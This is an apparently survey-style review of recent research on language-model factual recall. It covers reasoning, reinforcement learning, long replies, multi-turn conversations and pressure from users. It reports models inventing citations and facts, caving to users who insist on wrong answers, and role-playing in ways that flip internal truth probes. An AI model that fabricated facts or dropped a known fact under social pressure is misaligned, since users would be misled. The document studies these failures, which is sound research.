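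Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, investigated why reasoning helps models recall facts. They took Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, which can all run with thinking on or off, and sampled up to 100 answers to each of 2,000 questions. With thinking on, the models answered more questions correctly at least once, and the advantage often grew with the number of samples. Breaking hard questions into parts doesn't seem to explain this, since nearly all the questions asked for a single fact and thinking didn't clearly help more on the few complex ones.

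One possible cause is the extra computation that thinking provides before the model answers. A model runs the whole network again for every token it writes, whatever the words are. To isolate this effect, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, a set of simpler questions. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the gain didn't come only from switching the model into its thinking mode. On SimpleQA Verified, results got worse once the filler passed about 2,000 tokens.

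With its own thinking, the model scored 27.9% and 56.9%, so meaningless filler text alone gave more than three quarters of the improvement in single answers. The content of the thinking seems to matter more when a model gets many tries.

The other possible cause is that the model reminds itself of related facts. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from the model's thinking, removed any that restated the question or directly gave the answer, and showed the rest to the model with thinking off. These facts helped considerably more than filler of the same length. For example, when asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly named Jitari Malla. Given a list of the first nine kings from its own earlier thinking, it correctly named Birendra. Given filler instead, it named the seventh king.

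The king of Nepal is not an ideal example, because answering a question about the tenth king almost requires listing the kings and counting, which is a kind of reasoning. The experiment also has a more general weakness. The researchers removed only statements that tied the answer to the question, so the answer could still appear elsewhere in the list. Some of the benefit may have come from seeing the right name, as in a multiple-choice test.

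Facts that a model generates while thinking can also be false. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with search access to check every such fact. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of answers were correct when all the facts were true, and 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Much of this gap exists because hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared answers to the same question. A wrong answer is therefore more likely when the thinking contains a false fact, though nobody inserted false facts to test whether they were the cause. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) reports that thinking sometimes led a model to answer wrongly when it had answered correctly without thinking.

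In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) argue that models don't reason about facts as well as they can by default. They added the words "think step-by-step" to questions for four models that already reasoned before answering. Recall improved for all four, but only by 0.8 points on average. On maths problems, the same words slightly lowered the scores of three of the models. Ma and Hewitt suggest that the models had already learned to reason well about maths, because developers train them on it, but not about facts. This seems plausible, although the strongest model, GPT-5.2, improved about as much on maths as on facts.

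### Rewarding correct short answers

If developers have trained models to reason about maths but not to recall facts, they could train them to recall facts too. Ma and Hewitt used reinforcement learning to train OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B to reason about TriviaQA questions, rewarding it for correct answers rather than for answers people preferred. Its accuracy rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on TriviaQA, and from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches that it hadn't trained on.

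The model's thinking didn't look any better after training. Before training, when asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the model first considered Rabindranath Tagore and then settled on an "Abdul Hamid". After training, it named Rudyard Kipling immediately. This raises the question of whether the model needed to think at all.

Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, left the thinking out. They used instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, and told each model to reply with a single name or other short answer. The model sampled five answers to each training question, and a larger model gave each answer a reward of 1 if it was correct and 0 if it was not. Training then compared each answer with the other four. If answer $i$ has reward $r_i$, and the five rewards have mean $\bar{r}$ and standard deviation $s$, the adjustment depends on

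$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}.$$

Suppose the model gives five answers to a question and only one, "the Boardwalk", is correct. The mean reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the correct answer gets +2 and each wrong one gets −0.5. Training then makes "the Boardwalk" more likely and the other answers less likely. If all five answers are right or all five are wrong, they get the same reward, and the model learns nothing from that question.

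The researchers also removed every test question that asked for the same fact as a training question. For Natural Questions, they removed 310 of 3,610 test questions. A model therefore could not improve just by memorising the answers it saw in training.

They compared this method with three others. Supervised fine-tuning used the reference answers. DPO (direct preference optimisation) used pairs, and taught the model to prefer the reference answer to its own most common wrong answer. Rejection fine-tuning had the model sample answers, trained it on a correct one and repeated the process, but never used the wrong ones. These are the percentages of correct answers for Qwen2.5-7B:

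| Training | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4 | 49.4 | 17.0 | 4.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 23.7 | 51.8 | 22.1 | 4.0 |
| DPO | 22.9 | 52.4 | 17.8 | 4.2 |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 27.0 | 53.7 | 21.2 | 4.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 34.1 | 59.9 | 22.3 | 3.9 |

For all three models, reinforcement learning scored far higher than the alternatives on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the combination of learning from the model's own current answers and learning from its mistakes. On PopQA, which asks about many obscure subjects, reinforcement learning beat the best alternative by less than two points for each model.

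Larger models also improved. Qwen2.5-72B rose from 34.6% to 49.6% on Natural Questions. After training, the 7-billion-parameter model did about as well as the 72-billion-parameter model had before training, even though the method adds no new facts about the test questions.

Without further training, taking the most common of 32 sampled answers hardly helped. If a model gives the Haçienda, a wrong answer, a probability of 45% and the Boardwalk 40%, the Haçienda will usually win the vote. Asking the models to reason step by step helped more, but inconsistently and much less than reinforcement learning did.

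Some of the measured gain probably isn't better recall. To check the judge, the researchers had people mark 100 answers from before training and 100 from after. The judge accepted 45 of the earlier answers and 59 of the later ones, a gain of 14, while the people accepted 56 and 64, a gain of 8. The judge never accepted a wrong answer in this sample, but it rejected more correct answers before training than after, perhaps because training made the answers clearer. The difference between the two gains is uncertain because the sample is small, but it is a reason to treat the headline figures as somewhat too high.

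### Where the extra correct answers came from

To find out which errors the training fixed, Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question beforehand. They considered the questions from Natural Questions that the models had got wrong with greedy decoding. Training fixed about 52% of these errors when the right answer had appeared in 9 to 16 of the samples, and about 84% when it had appeared in more than half. It fixed 6–13% even when the right answer had never appeared. The training did not cover the facts tested, so the obvious explanation is that the models already stored many of them but gave them too low a probability.

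Repeated sampling suggests that training mostly improved the models' recall of facts they already stored. After training, the models found a right answer in one or two tries about as often as they had in 16 or 32 tries before. With 256 tries, most of the gap between the trained and untrained models closed. If training had added many new facts, the trained models should have kept a clear lead no matter how many tries the untrained ones got.

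But some right answers among 256 tries are lucky guesses, so the closing gap doesn't show that the models knew all those facts before reinforcement learning. The training might also have made them better guessers. In contrast, Gekhman and colleagues found that the advantage of thinking remained after 100 samples and was often larger. Thinking may let a model reach some answers it would almost never give otherwise, while reinforcement learning mostly raises the chance of answers it could already give.

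It isn't clear what the models learned that helped with facts they hadn't trained on. Yang and colleagues trained separate models on equal numbers of easy, middling and hard questions. Training on questions whose right answer had never appeared in 128 samples helped most, producing 83% of the gain from the full training set. The researchers think that right answers to these questions occasionally turned up during training, which then reinforced them. Training on questions that the model already usually answered correctly still produced 31% of the full gain. The model could learn little from these about recalling difficult facts, so part of the improvement may have come from learning what sort of answer the test required.

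Yang and colleagues found that the gains carried over to other sets of questions, except SimpleQA, which shouldn't happen if that were the whole explanation. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) likewise reports better recall of common facts that a model had previously failed to produce and hadn't trained on. However, Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Access*, tested what appears to be the same method and found almost no transfer. After training on questions that require several facts, their Qwen2.5-7B went from 28.7% to 28.5% on Natural Questions. The task wasn't quite the same, because they also gave the model a few related facts with each question, but the result suggests that the choice of training questions matters a lot.

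The clear failure was SimpleQA, where none of the methods made a meaningful difference and all three models scored between 3% and 6% before and after. Yang and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of rewards. If a model has a 1% chance of answering a question correctly, about 95% of its groups of five answers will be entirely wrong, and it will learn nothing from them.

This can't be the full explanation, because models trained on the other datasets received plenty of rewards and still didn't improve much on SimpleQA. Ma and Hewitt's model, trained on TriviaQA, gained only 0.6 points on SimpleQA, which could be chance. The simplest explanation is that models of this size never stored most of the answers, and Yang and colleagues suggest that SimpleQA exceeds the models' capacity for facts. A SimpleQA score can also rise without the model recalling more facts. *Do Factuality Methods Make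 LLMs More Factual?* (2026) retested another reinforcement learning method and reproduced its gain, but after training the model declined 93% of the questions and answered fewer correctly than before.

### Whether recall is now the main bottleneck

Calderon and colleagues claim that recall, not storage, is now the main obstacle to factual accuracy in leading models. Their main evidence is their WikiProfile test, where such models had stored nearly all the facts. Thinking also recovers far more stored facts than unstored ones, which is good additional evidence. The claim is probably right for well-documented facts and the largest models.

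It is much weaker elsewhere. Even the largest Gemma 3 model had failed to store nearly a quarter of the same facts. Large models may also fail to store rare facts from outside Wikipedia. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) tested 38 models on scholarly references and found that recall depended on model size and how often the topic appeared in the training text. The paper attributes this to limited capacity. It measured only recall, so some of the missing references may have been in the weights, but larger models did recall more of the obscure ones.

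The evidence for the problem and the evidence for the remedy also come from different models. The WikiProfile result describes models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3, while the reinforcement learning experiments used open models with at most 72 billion parameters. Leading models may have less to gain, since their developers have already trained them heavily. The facts that GPT-5 still can't recall after thinking may also include some that it learned the way Allen-Zhu and Li's models learned about Anya, and more reinforcement learning might not help with those.

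The most important result for carry-over is that ordinary instruction-tuned models stored facts they failed to produce in their answers, and a round of training that took fairly little compute got them to produce more of those facts. Yang and colleagues didn't test the pre-trained versions, so it is unknown whether dialogue training made the facts harder to recall or they had always been hard to recall.

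These studies have not shown that the gains carry over to conversation. Yang and colleagues asked for one short answer to one question, and most of the other experiments were similar. *KnowMT-Bench* (2025) found that models' answers became less factual when the same questions came at the end of a longer dialogue. Learning to reply "the Boardwalk" when asked for a single name also does not train a model to include that fact partway through a history of Oasis.

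## Why known facts come out wrong in long replies and long conversations

Chatbot users often ask for something long, such as a history of a band, or ask several questions in a row and dispute the answers. A model's weights don't change during a reply or a conversation, so neither can erase a stored fact. If a model names the Boardwalk in a short answer and King Tut's in a long one, it still has the fact but failed to recall it in the long answer. It's hard to measure how often this happens, because longer replies and conversations usually also call for more obscure facts.

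### Five facts at once

*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) introduces SLAQ (Short-Long Form Alignment for Factual Question Answering), which tests a model on the same facts in separate short answers and in one long answer. The researchers took 600 Wikipedia articles, half of them popular and half obscure. For each article, OpenAI's o3-mini wrote five questions, 3,000 in all, plus one long request for the same five facts together. The researchers checked these by hand and corrected the 77 that had problems. They tested 16 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the answers, and agreed with a person on 92% of the short ones and 95% of the long ones.

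Nearly all the models did better on the separate questions. Within the long replies, accuracy fell steadily, from 51.3% on the first fact requested to 30.1% on the fifth. The researchers think keeping track of several requests at once makes recall progressively harder.

Some of this drop probably comes from the questions themselves. Most of the models scored between 30% and 50% on the separate questions, below the 51.3% for the first part of a long request. Being part of a long request shouldn't make a question easier, so it's more likely that o3-mini tended to begin with the most prominent fact in each article and then move on to lesser ones. Shuffling the five questions would show how much of the 21-point drop is due to position.

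To measure consistency, the researchers marked each fact $k$ twice. $S_k$ is 1 if the model answered the separate question correctly and 0 if not, and $L_k$ is the same for the long reply. The alignment score is the share of the $N$ facts on which the two marks agree:

$$\text{Align} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[S_k = L_k].$$

Nearly every model scored between 73% and 78%, whatever its size. This score counts two wrong answers as agreement, even if they are different, so a model that got everything wrong both times would score 100%. A second score, signed alignment, counts +1 for a fact that is right both times, −1 for one that is wrong both times and 0 for one that is right only once. Its average was negative for all 16 models, from −0.01 to −0.51, so every model got more facts wrong both times than right both times.

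The two scores together give a rough idea of how many known facts came out wrong. A model with an alignment of 75% and a signed score of −0.25, near the middle of the range, must have got 25% of the facts right both times and 50% wrong both times. The answers for the other 25% didn't match, and in most mismatches the separate answer was the right one. Such a model would therefore have got wrong between a third and a half of the facts it could state correctly when asked about them separately.

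That is a big loss, but length doesn't explain all of it. Some facts came out right only in the long reply, which suggests that part of the mismatch is ordinary sensitivity to wording. The figures also come only from small models.

In four Qwen models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, ul Islam and colleagues disabled parts of the network one at a time to find which ones each answer depended on. When a model got a fact right in both a short and a long reply, the parts behind the two answers overlapped by 32%. When it got the fact right in only one, they overlapped by 27%. A simple classifier using several measures of this kind was right about three-quarters of the time in predicting whether the two answers would match, compared with half the time for guessing. The models may therefore use somewhat different parts of the network to produce the same fact in short and long replies. But the difference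 in overlap is small, and some of it could arise because right and wrong answers contain different words.

### Whether errors spread or the facts run out

Longer text contains more errors, for several possible reasons. An early mistake may lead to others, which researchers call error propagation. The model may become less accurate because it has more text to take into account. Or it may use up the facts it knows best and turn to ones it knows less well.

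In their 2025 study of response length, Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people at set lengths. The share of claims that were true fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, accuracy fell only from 98.1% to 96.9%. These drops are much smaller than those in SLAQ. GPT-4o is a stronger model than the ones SLAQ tested, and it could choose which facts to include.

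In a test for error propagation, GPT-4o completed biographies whose first sentence had been made false. In one case, Harrison Ford's birth date was changed from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943. The rest of the text was 91.2% accurate after the false opening and 90.8% after the original one. This rules out a general collapse after one mistake, but little else in a biography depends on the birth date, so the model could easily get the rest right. Calling Ford a racing driver in the first sentence would have been a harder test.

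False text can hurt performance in other settings. *PHRBench* (2026) tested 18 models with added text that was either truthful or hallucinated. GPT-5.2 scored 61.6% with the truthful text and 44.7% with the hallucinated text, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 57.5% and 48.4%. The added text was presumably more relevant to the answers than a birth date is to the rest of an actor's life.

In SLAQ, errors also seem to spread within a long reply. After four correct answers, the next answer was right 57% of the time, compared with a baseline of 30%. After three wrong answers, it was right 24% of the time, compared with a baseline of 45%. Ul Islam and colleagues call this pattern momentum.

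Streaks like these would appear even if no answer affected the next. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of getting each fact right on half of the topics and a 20% chance on the other half. If it gets the first four facts right, the topic is almost certainly one it knows well, so its chance of getting the fifth right is about 60%. If it gets the first three wrong, the topic is probably one it knows badly, so its chance of getting the fourth right is 24%. The example is invented, but these two results are very close to the real figures, and SLAQ's topics were also split evenly by design, half popular and half obscure.

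Zhao and colleagues used a measure that largely avoids this problem. Mark each claim $t$ in a biography 0 if it is true and 1 if it is false, and let $d_t$ be that mark minus the average mark of the biography's $N$ claims. The tendency of errors to occur $k$ claims apart is then

$$r_k = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{N-k} d_t \, d_{t+k}}{\sum_{t=1}^{N} d_t^2}.$$

The formula subtracts each biography's own error rate, so an obscure subject with many errors doesn't produce a correlation by itself. The correlation between neighbouring claims, $r_1$, was about 0.1, and correlations at greater distances were close to zero. So errors cluster slightly, but this may only be because neighbouring claims are about equally hard.

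The amount of earlier text made no clear difference to accuracy. GPT-4o wrote between 100 and about 400 words on a person's early life, then 200 words on the person's career. The career sections were 92.5% accurate after the shortest openings and 92.3% after the longest. However, even the longest openings were short compared with many chatbot conversations, which run to thousands of words.

Zhao and colleagues then tested the remaining explanation, that the model was running out of facts. They compared replies that spent 400 words on one topic with replies that spent 200 words on each of two. GPT-4o was 86.0% accurate when it wrote about early life and career in separate replies, and 88.3% accurate when it covered both in each reply. For early life and personal life, the figures were 82.5% and 85.4%. Since the replies were equally long, the difference must come from how much the model had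 to write about each topic. The researchers conclude that running out of reliable facts is the main reason longer replies are less accurate.

If they are right, many of the errors in a long reply involve facts that the model never knew well and might also get wrong if asked directly, rather than known facts that came out wrong. This can't explain SLAQ's mismatches, because its short and long versions asked for the same facts.

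One of the study's own examples doesn't fit either. In a 100-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru, GPT-4o correctly wrote that he became chief justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court in February 2010. In a 200-word biography, it gave the year as 2009. Zhao and colleagues treat the wrong year as a speculative detail that the model added to fill the space, but the shorter biography shows that GPT-4o could state the correct date.

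### More turns or harder questions

In a conversation, a user's third question is usually harder than the first. HalluHard, the test by Fan and colleagues, has 950 opening questions on legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. A language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, making three turns per conversation. On every topic except programming, the model under test must cite a source for each factual claim, and an automatic judge looks up the source and reads the relevant parts.

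Fan and colleagues define a hallucination as a statement supported by neither the model's parametric knowledge nor the documents in the conversation. Outsiders can't search a commercial model's training text, so the researchers check citations instead. A claim counts as hallucinated if the cited source doesn't exist, if any detail of the citation is wrong, or if the source doesn't fully support the claim. A true statement with the wrong year in its citation therefore counts the same as an invented one. In programming, a whole reply counts as hallucinated if its code installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist.

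To limit costs, the researchers ran 100 conversations per model in each of the three subjects with citations and 200 in programming, and checked up to five claims per reply. The table shows hallucination rates in percent for some of the models.

| Model | Average | Programming | Legal cases | Research | Medical guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.8 | 50.3 | 52.8 | 91.1 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.2 with thinking | 53.8 | 32.2 | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 |
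| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9 | 31.7 | 46.0 | 84.1 | 85.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0 | 25.7 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 30.2 | 29.0 | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 |

All these models date from 2025, and newer ones probably do better. GPT-5.2, released four months after GPT-5, scored 13 points lower on average when both ran without thinking.

The rates don't mean that 60% of what Claude Opus 4.5 tells its users is false. On research questions, 39% of its claims had a faulty citation, while 84% had content that the source didn't support. So it often named a real paper but attributed something to it that the paper doesn't contain. Fan and colleagues suggest this happens because titles appear all over the web, while the details appear only in the papers. Models may never have stored many of those details, so HalluHard is a better test of missing facts than of stored facts that come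 out wrong.

In the three subjects with citations, hallucination rates rose from one turn to the next. Fan and colleagues argue that the models were building on their own mistakes. On research questions, GPT-5.2 without thinking repeated 34 of its 166 incorrect first-turn references later in the conversation, and Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256. In programming, the rate fell over the turns. The researchers think this is because those conversations narrow from a broad request to a specific fix.

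But conversations about research also move from general questions to the details of particular papers, where models' knowledge is weakest. Harder follow-up questions could produce the whole rise even if no errors spread. Claude's ten repeated references can't account for much of the rise.

Scores also fall over the course of real conversations. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tested models on questions that patients had asked, in their original order. GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on the opening questions, 64.3 on the first follow-ups and 59.0 on the second follow-ups. These figures don't separate the effect of a longer conversation from the effect of a harder question.

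To separate them, researchers have to keep the task the same and change only how they deliver it. One method is to compare giving the model a problem one piece per turn with giving it all the pieces at once. *FOUND IN CONVERSATION* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) reports that in an earlier test of this kind, 15 leading models did 39% worse on average when the pieces came one at a time. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026), splitting the task lowered the average accuracy of eight models by 36.3 points. Adding neutral discussion, which changed neither the task nor the answer, lowered it by a further 4.4 points.

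For a question like the one about Oasis, the 4.4 points are probably a better guide than the 36.3. In a split task, the model often answers before it has all the information, fills the gaps with assumptions and then sticks to them. Asking where Oasis first played leaves no such gaps. Even the smaller figure comes from programming, database queries, software commands and maths, so it may not apply to recalling facts. The newest models, GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4, also kept at least 85% accuracy on programming tasks however the conversation went.

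A model's own earlier replies seem to cause some of these errors. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports that models do worse on maths problems split across turns when their past replies stay in the conversation. A detail the model invented in one turn can carry through several more into the final answer.

Chen, Wu and Leskovec showed that training can remove most of the loss, at least in models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They first trained each model to ask for missing information instead of guessing. They then gave one copy of the model a whole problem at once and another copy the same problem piece by piece, and trained the second copy to bring its token probabilities closer to the first's. Afterwards, the models' scores on split maths problems were 92–100% of their original scores on whole ones. No stronger model supplied the solutions, so the models could already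 solve these problems and had failed only because the problems arrived in pieces.

Very long conversations may reduce accuracy much more. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes 100-turn conversations in which the questions never got harder. From turn 21 onwards, accuracy was only 10–14% when the models had the full conversation, but 82–86% when they had a verified summary instead. This is strong evidence that length alone can lower accuracy. However, the models were fairly old (Llama 3 70B, Gemma 3 12B and GPT-4o-mini), and an early slip in a reasoning task can spoil later steps, whereas a wrong answer about Oasis wouldn't spoil a later answer about Blur.

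*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) is the closest of these studies to plain factual questions. It split up questions and had models answer them both closed-book and with documents. The models did worse on split questions in both cases. Llama 3.3 70B scored 5.1 points higher than a Gemma model on whole questions, but the two were level on split ones. A single-question test can therefore be a poor guide to which model is better in conversation.

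### Leading questions

The wording of a question can suggest an answer without stating it. *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) defines the framing effect as a change in a model's responses caused by the phrasing of a question, while the evidence and the fact it establishes stay the same. This excludes cases where the user supplies new information.

The framing of a question seems to have a real but small effect when the model is given the evidence. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (Yun, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, summaries of clinical trials and asked them paired questions, such as how effective a treatment was and how *ineffective* it was. The two replies reached the same conclusion 72.0% of the time, compared with 76.2% for two replies to the same positive question. Most of the disagreement was therefore ordinary variation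 between replies, and the framing added about four percentage points.

In four-turn conversations, the gap grew to about eight points (78.4% against 70.7%). By then the user had also mentioned a friend's experience and online testimonials and had announced a decision, so the test was closer to persuasion than to framing. The study measured only whether replies agreed with each other, not whether they were correct.

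Kim and colleagues used a stricter test, in which a model had to answer every variant of a question correctly. They wrote more than 54,000 questions about 756 cases from law, finance, medicine and robotics. For one legal problem, the variants included "Is this a courts question?" and "This is not a courts question, correct?" Nine open models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters had good average accuracy but passed the test in almost no cases.

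This second result is not as bad as it looks, because each case with yes/no questions has at least 54 such variants. A model with an independent 95% chance of getting each variant right would get all 54 right only 6% of the time.

Both studies gave the models the evidence, so they tested how models read it rather than how well they recall facts. The WikiProfile experiment by Calderon and colleagues is better evidence about recall. In that experiment, rewording a question made no significant difference, but none of the rewordings hinted at an answer.

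### When the user insists on a wrong answer

When a user states a false claim outright, such as that Oasis first played at the Haçienda, the model gets a much stronger cue than a hint. Models trained to sound warm were especially likely to go along with such claims. *Knowledge After Collapse* (Dutta, Patil and Bajaj, 2026) studied whether a model can still produce the right answer once it has accepted a wrong one.

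The Knowledge Answer Divergence method starts by asking a factual question in two different wordings, and continues only if the model answers both correctly. The user then proposes a plausible wrong answer over up to four turns, by contradicting the model, asserting the answer confidently, insisting on it and citing an authority. As soon as the model accepts the wrong answer, the researchers save the conversation. They continue separate copies of it with different follow-ups, so that one follow-up can't affect another.

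The main experiment tested eight small models, none larger than 9 billion parameters, on 1,500 questions. The best model answered only 21% of the questions correctly in both wordings. The table shows what happened to the facts that four of the models knew at the start.

| Model | Facts known at the start | Accepted the false answer | Then correct in the same conversation | Then correct in a new conversation |
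|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 313 | 300 (96%) | 24 (8%) | 267 (89%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 67 | 62 (93%) | 62 (100%) | 54 (87%) |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 241 | 199 (83%) | 185 (93%) | 194 (97%) |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 287 | 159 (55%) | 143 (90%) | 151 (95%) |

The Llama and DeepSeek models accepted the false answer about equally often. When the researchers asked again, the DeepSeek model gave the right answer every time, but the Llama model hardly ever did. Counting only how often the models accepted the false answer would not have shown this difference.

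The last two columns aren't strictly comparable, because the final question had different wording in each. Dutta and colleagues therefore ran a tighter test on 46 conversations in which Llama 3.2 3B had accepted the false answer. The final question was now always the same, and told the model to ignore earlier claims and answer from its own knowledge. Only the preceding conversation varied:

| What came before the final question | Correct answers out of 46 |
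|---|---|
| The full conversation, with the user's pressure | 16 |
| The original question and the model's correct answer | 32 |
| The original question and a neutral acknowledgement | 42 |
| Nothing | 41 |

The model evidently still had access to the fact in nearly all of these cases, but the argument with the user kept the fact out of its reply. Of the differences tested, only the one between 16 and 42 was statistically reliable. An earlier run with the full conversation produced 7 correct answers instead of 16, so the exact figure depends on the technical set-up. The same test found no reliable difference for the Qwen and DeepSeek models.

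Asking again in a new conversation didn't generally help larger models either. Dutta and colleagues tested six models with 20 to 120 billion parameters from the Gemma, GPT-OSS and Qwen families. In the 87 cases where one of these accepted the false answer, it answered correctly 79 times when the researchers asked again in the same conversation and 75 times in a new one. The most severe failures to recover came from two small versions of Llama 3.2. The one with 1 billion parameters answered correctly in 10 of 93 cases in the same conversation, but in 73 of 93 in a new one. Size also helped models resist the pressure in the first place. On 78 questions that all three Qwen 3.5 models knew, the 9-billion-parameter version accepted the false answer 45 percentage points less often than the 2-billion-parameter version.

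Even for Llama 3.2 3B, the result depends on an unusually persistent user. In conversations with ordinary disagreement, the model recovered in 32 of 47 cases with the conversation intact and in 39 of 47 without it. The exact wording also matters a lot. Two of the researchers wrote twelve other ways to press a false answer in a single message. On average, three models accepted the false answer 13 to 29 points less often with these than with the standard message.

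One of the experiments compared spreading the same pressure over several messages with putting it all in the last one. Spreading it out raised the rate at which Qwen 3.5 4B accepted the false answer by 27 points, but had no reliable effect on the Llama model or on a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters.

A model that fails to recover may decline to answer or hedge instead of repeating the error. In an earlier set of 126 replies from five models, all with the full conversation intact, 68 were correct, 36 declined to answer or hedged, 20 endorsed the false answer and 2 gave some other answer. Models repeated the false claim more often when it stood as a plain assertion that the model had accepted (70 of 167 cases) than when it appeared as a quotation that nobody had verified (13 cases).

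Dutta and colleagues tried having a model check itself when it changes its answer under pressure. The model answers the question twice more without seeing the conversation, and gives the result only if the two answers agree. This removed the few false answers that had persisted, 2 in 200. But because the check ignores everything the user says, it also keeps the model from accepting valid corrections. On a separate set of questions where the user's correction was right, the number of correct answers fell from 163 out of 200 to zero.

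### Signals of truth inside the model

Probes like those in the earlier experiments use a model's activations to tell right answers from wrong ones. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested whether such a probe still works after a long conversation.

They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B. The probe learned from yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, each with both possible answers. If $\phi(q,a)$ is the probe's score for answer $a$ to question $q$, with $a^+$ the true answer and $a^-$ the false one, then

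$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \big[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\big].$$

A positive margin means that the probe generally scores true answers above false ones. With the first version of the probe, the margin turned negative when a user declared it "opposite day" and asked for false answers, so the probe may have been detecting which answer suited the conversation rather than which was true. The researchers then added opposite-day examples to the training data to make the probe robust to this trick.

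Even the improved probe failed after certain conversations. In one, the model discussed whether it was conscious, and in another it praised the spiritual power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god. On questions about the topic of the conversation, the margin turned negative, meaning the probe scored false answers above true ones. Gemma's accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 78% to zero. On unrelated general questions, the margin stayed positive and Gemma's accuracy fell only from 99% to 95%.

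Lampinen and colleagues think it more likely that the model was playing a role than that the conversation had changed its beliefs, and their other results support this. In a scripted debate between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin swung back and forth as the speakers alternated. A real change of belief would be unlikely to reverse with every speech. Replaying a conversation that Gemma hadn't written had much the same effect as a conversation it had taken part in, while stories that were plainly science fiction had much less effect.

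The evidence comes from a few fairly extreme conversations, and some of the questions about consciousness have no settled answer. Lampinen and colleagues also didn't show that the signal they measured causes the model's answers. This effect was stronger in larger models, unlike the failure to recover in the small Llama models. It was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and almost absent in the 4-billion-parameter one.

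The result is a problem for anyone using probes to find out what a chatbot knows mid-conversation. The probes that revealed hidden knowledge in *Inside-Out* worked on single questions with nothing before them. After a long argument about where Oasis first played, a similar probe might score the Haçienda above the Boardwalk, even though the model would name the Boardwalk in a new conversation.

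## Why models guess instead of saying they do not know

A model that never stored where Oasis first played could avoid an error by replying that it does not know, but chatbots often name a plausible club instead. Researchers have offered two main explanations. The first is that fine-tuning trains models to imitate people who know more than the models do. The second is that both pre-training and the usual tests score a guess above "I don't know".

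### Imitating people who know more

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the argument about imitation in a 2023 talk that The Decoder reported. Goldberg (2023) explained it in more detail in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. Leo Gao's *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* had made the similar point in 2021 that the person whose answers a model copies may know more than the model.

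Goldberg argues that fine-tuning can teach a model to make things up, because the people who write the examples can't see which facts the model learned in pre-training. Suppose an example asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo and gives the correct answer, *Solo*. If the model learned the title in pre-training, the example trains it to answer questions with facts it has stored. If it didn't, the example still trains it to produce the title. The model might simply memorise this one answer, which is harmless but not very useful. It might instead generalise, as developers want, and learn to answer such questions with a likely-sounding title.

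One reader of Goldberg's essay asked how a model could learn to lie from answers that are all true. The reply is that a model that doesn't know the fact can answer *Solo* only by guessing, so training on that example rewards a lucky guess.

The same mismatch arises when developers train a small model on the replies of a stronger chatbot. The small model lacks many of the facts in those replies, so it learns to make facts up. It may also learn to withhold facts it has, because the stronger chatbot declined to give them.

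Schulman and Goldberg both recommended reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and gets a score for each. Invented answers are usually wrong, so they should score poorly and the model should learn to stop inventing them. Schulman thought that fine-tuning could show a model how to express doubt, but that teaching it when to do so required reinforcement learning. Goldberg noticed that if a model never says "I don't know", there is no such reply to reward, so some fine-tuning on these replies has to come first. Schulman also conceded that OpenAI's reward model predicted only which of two replies people would prefer, and that people prefer replies that sound right.

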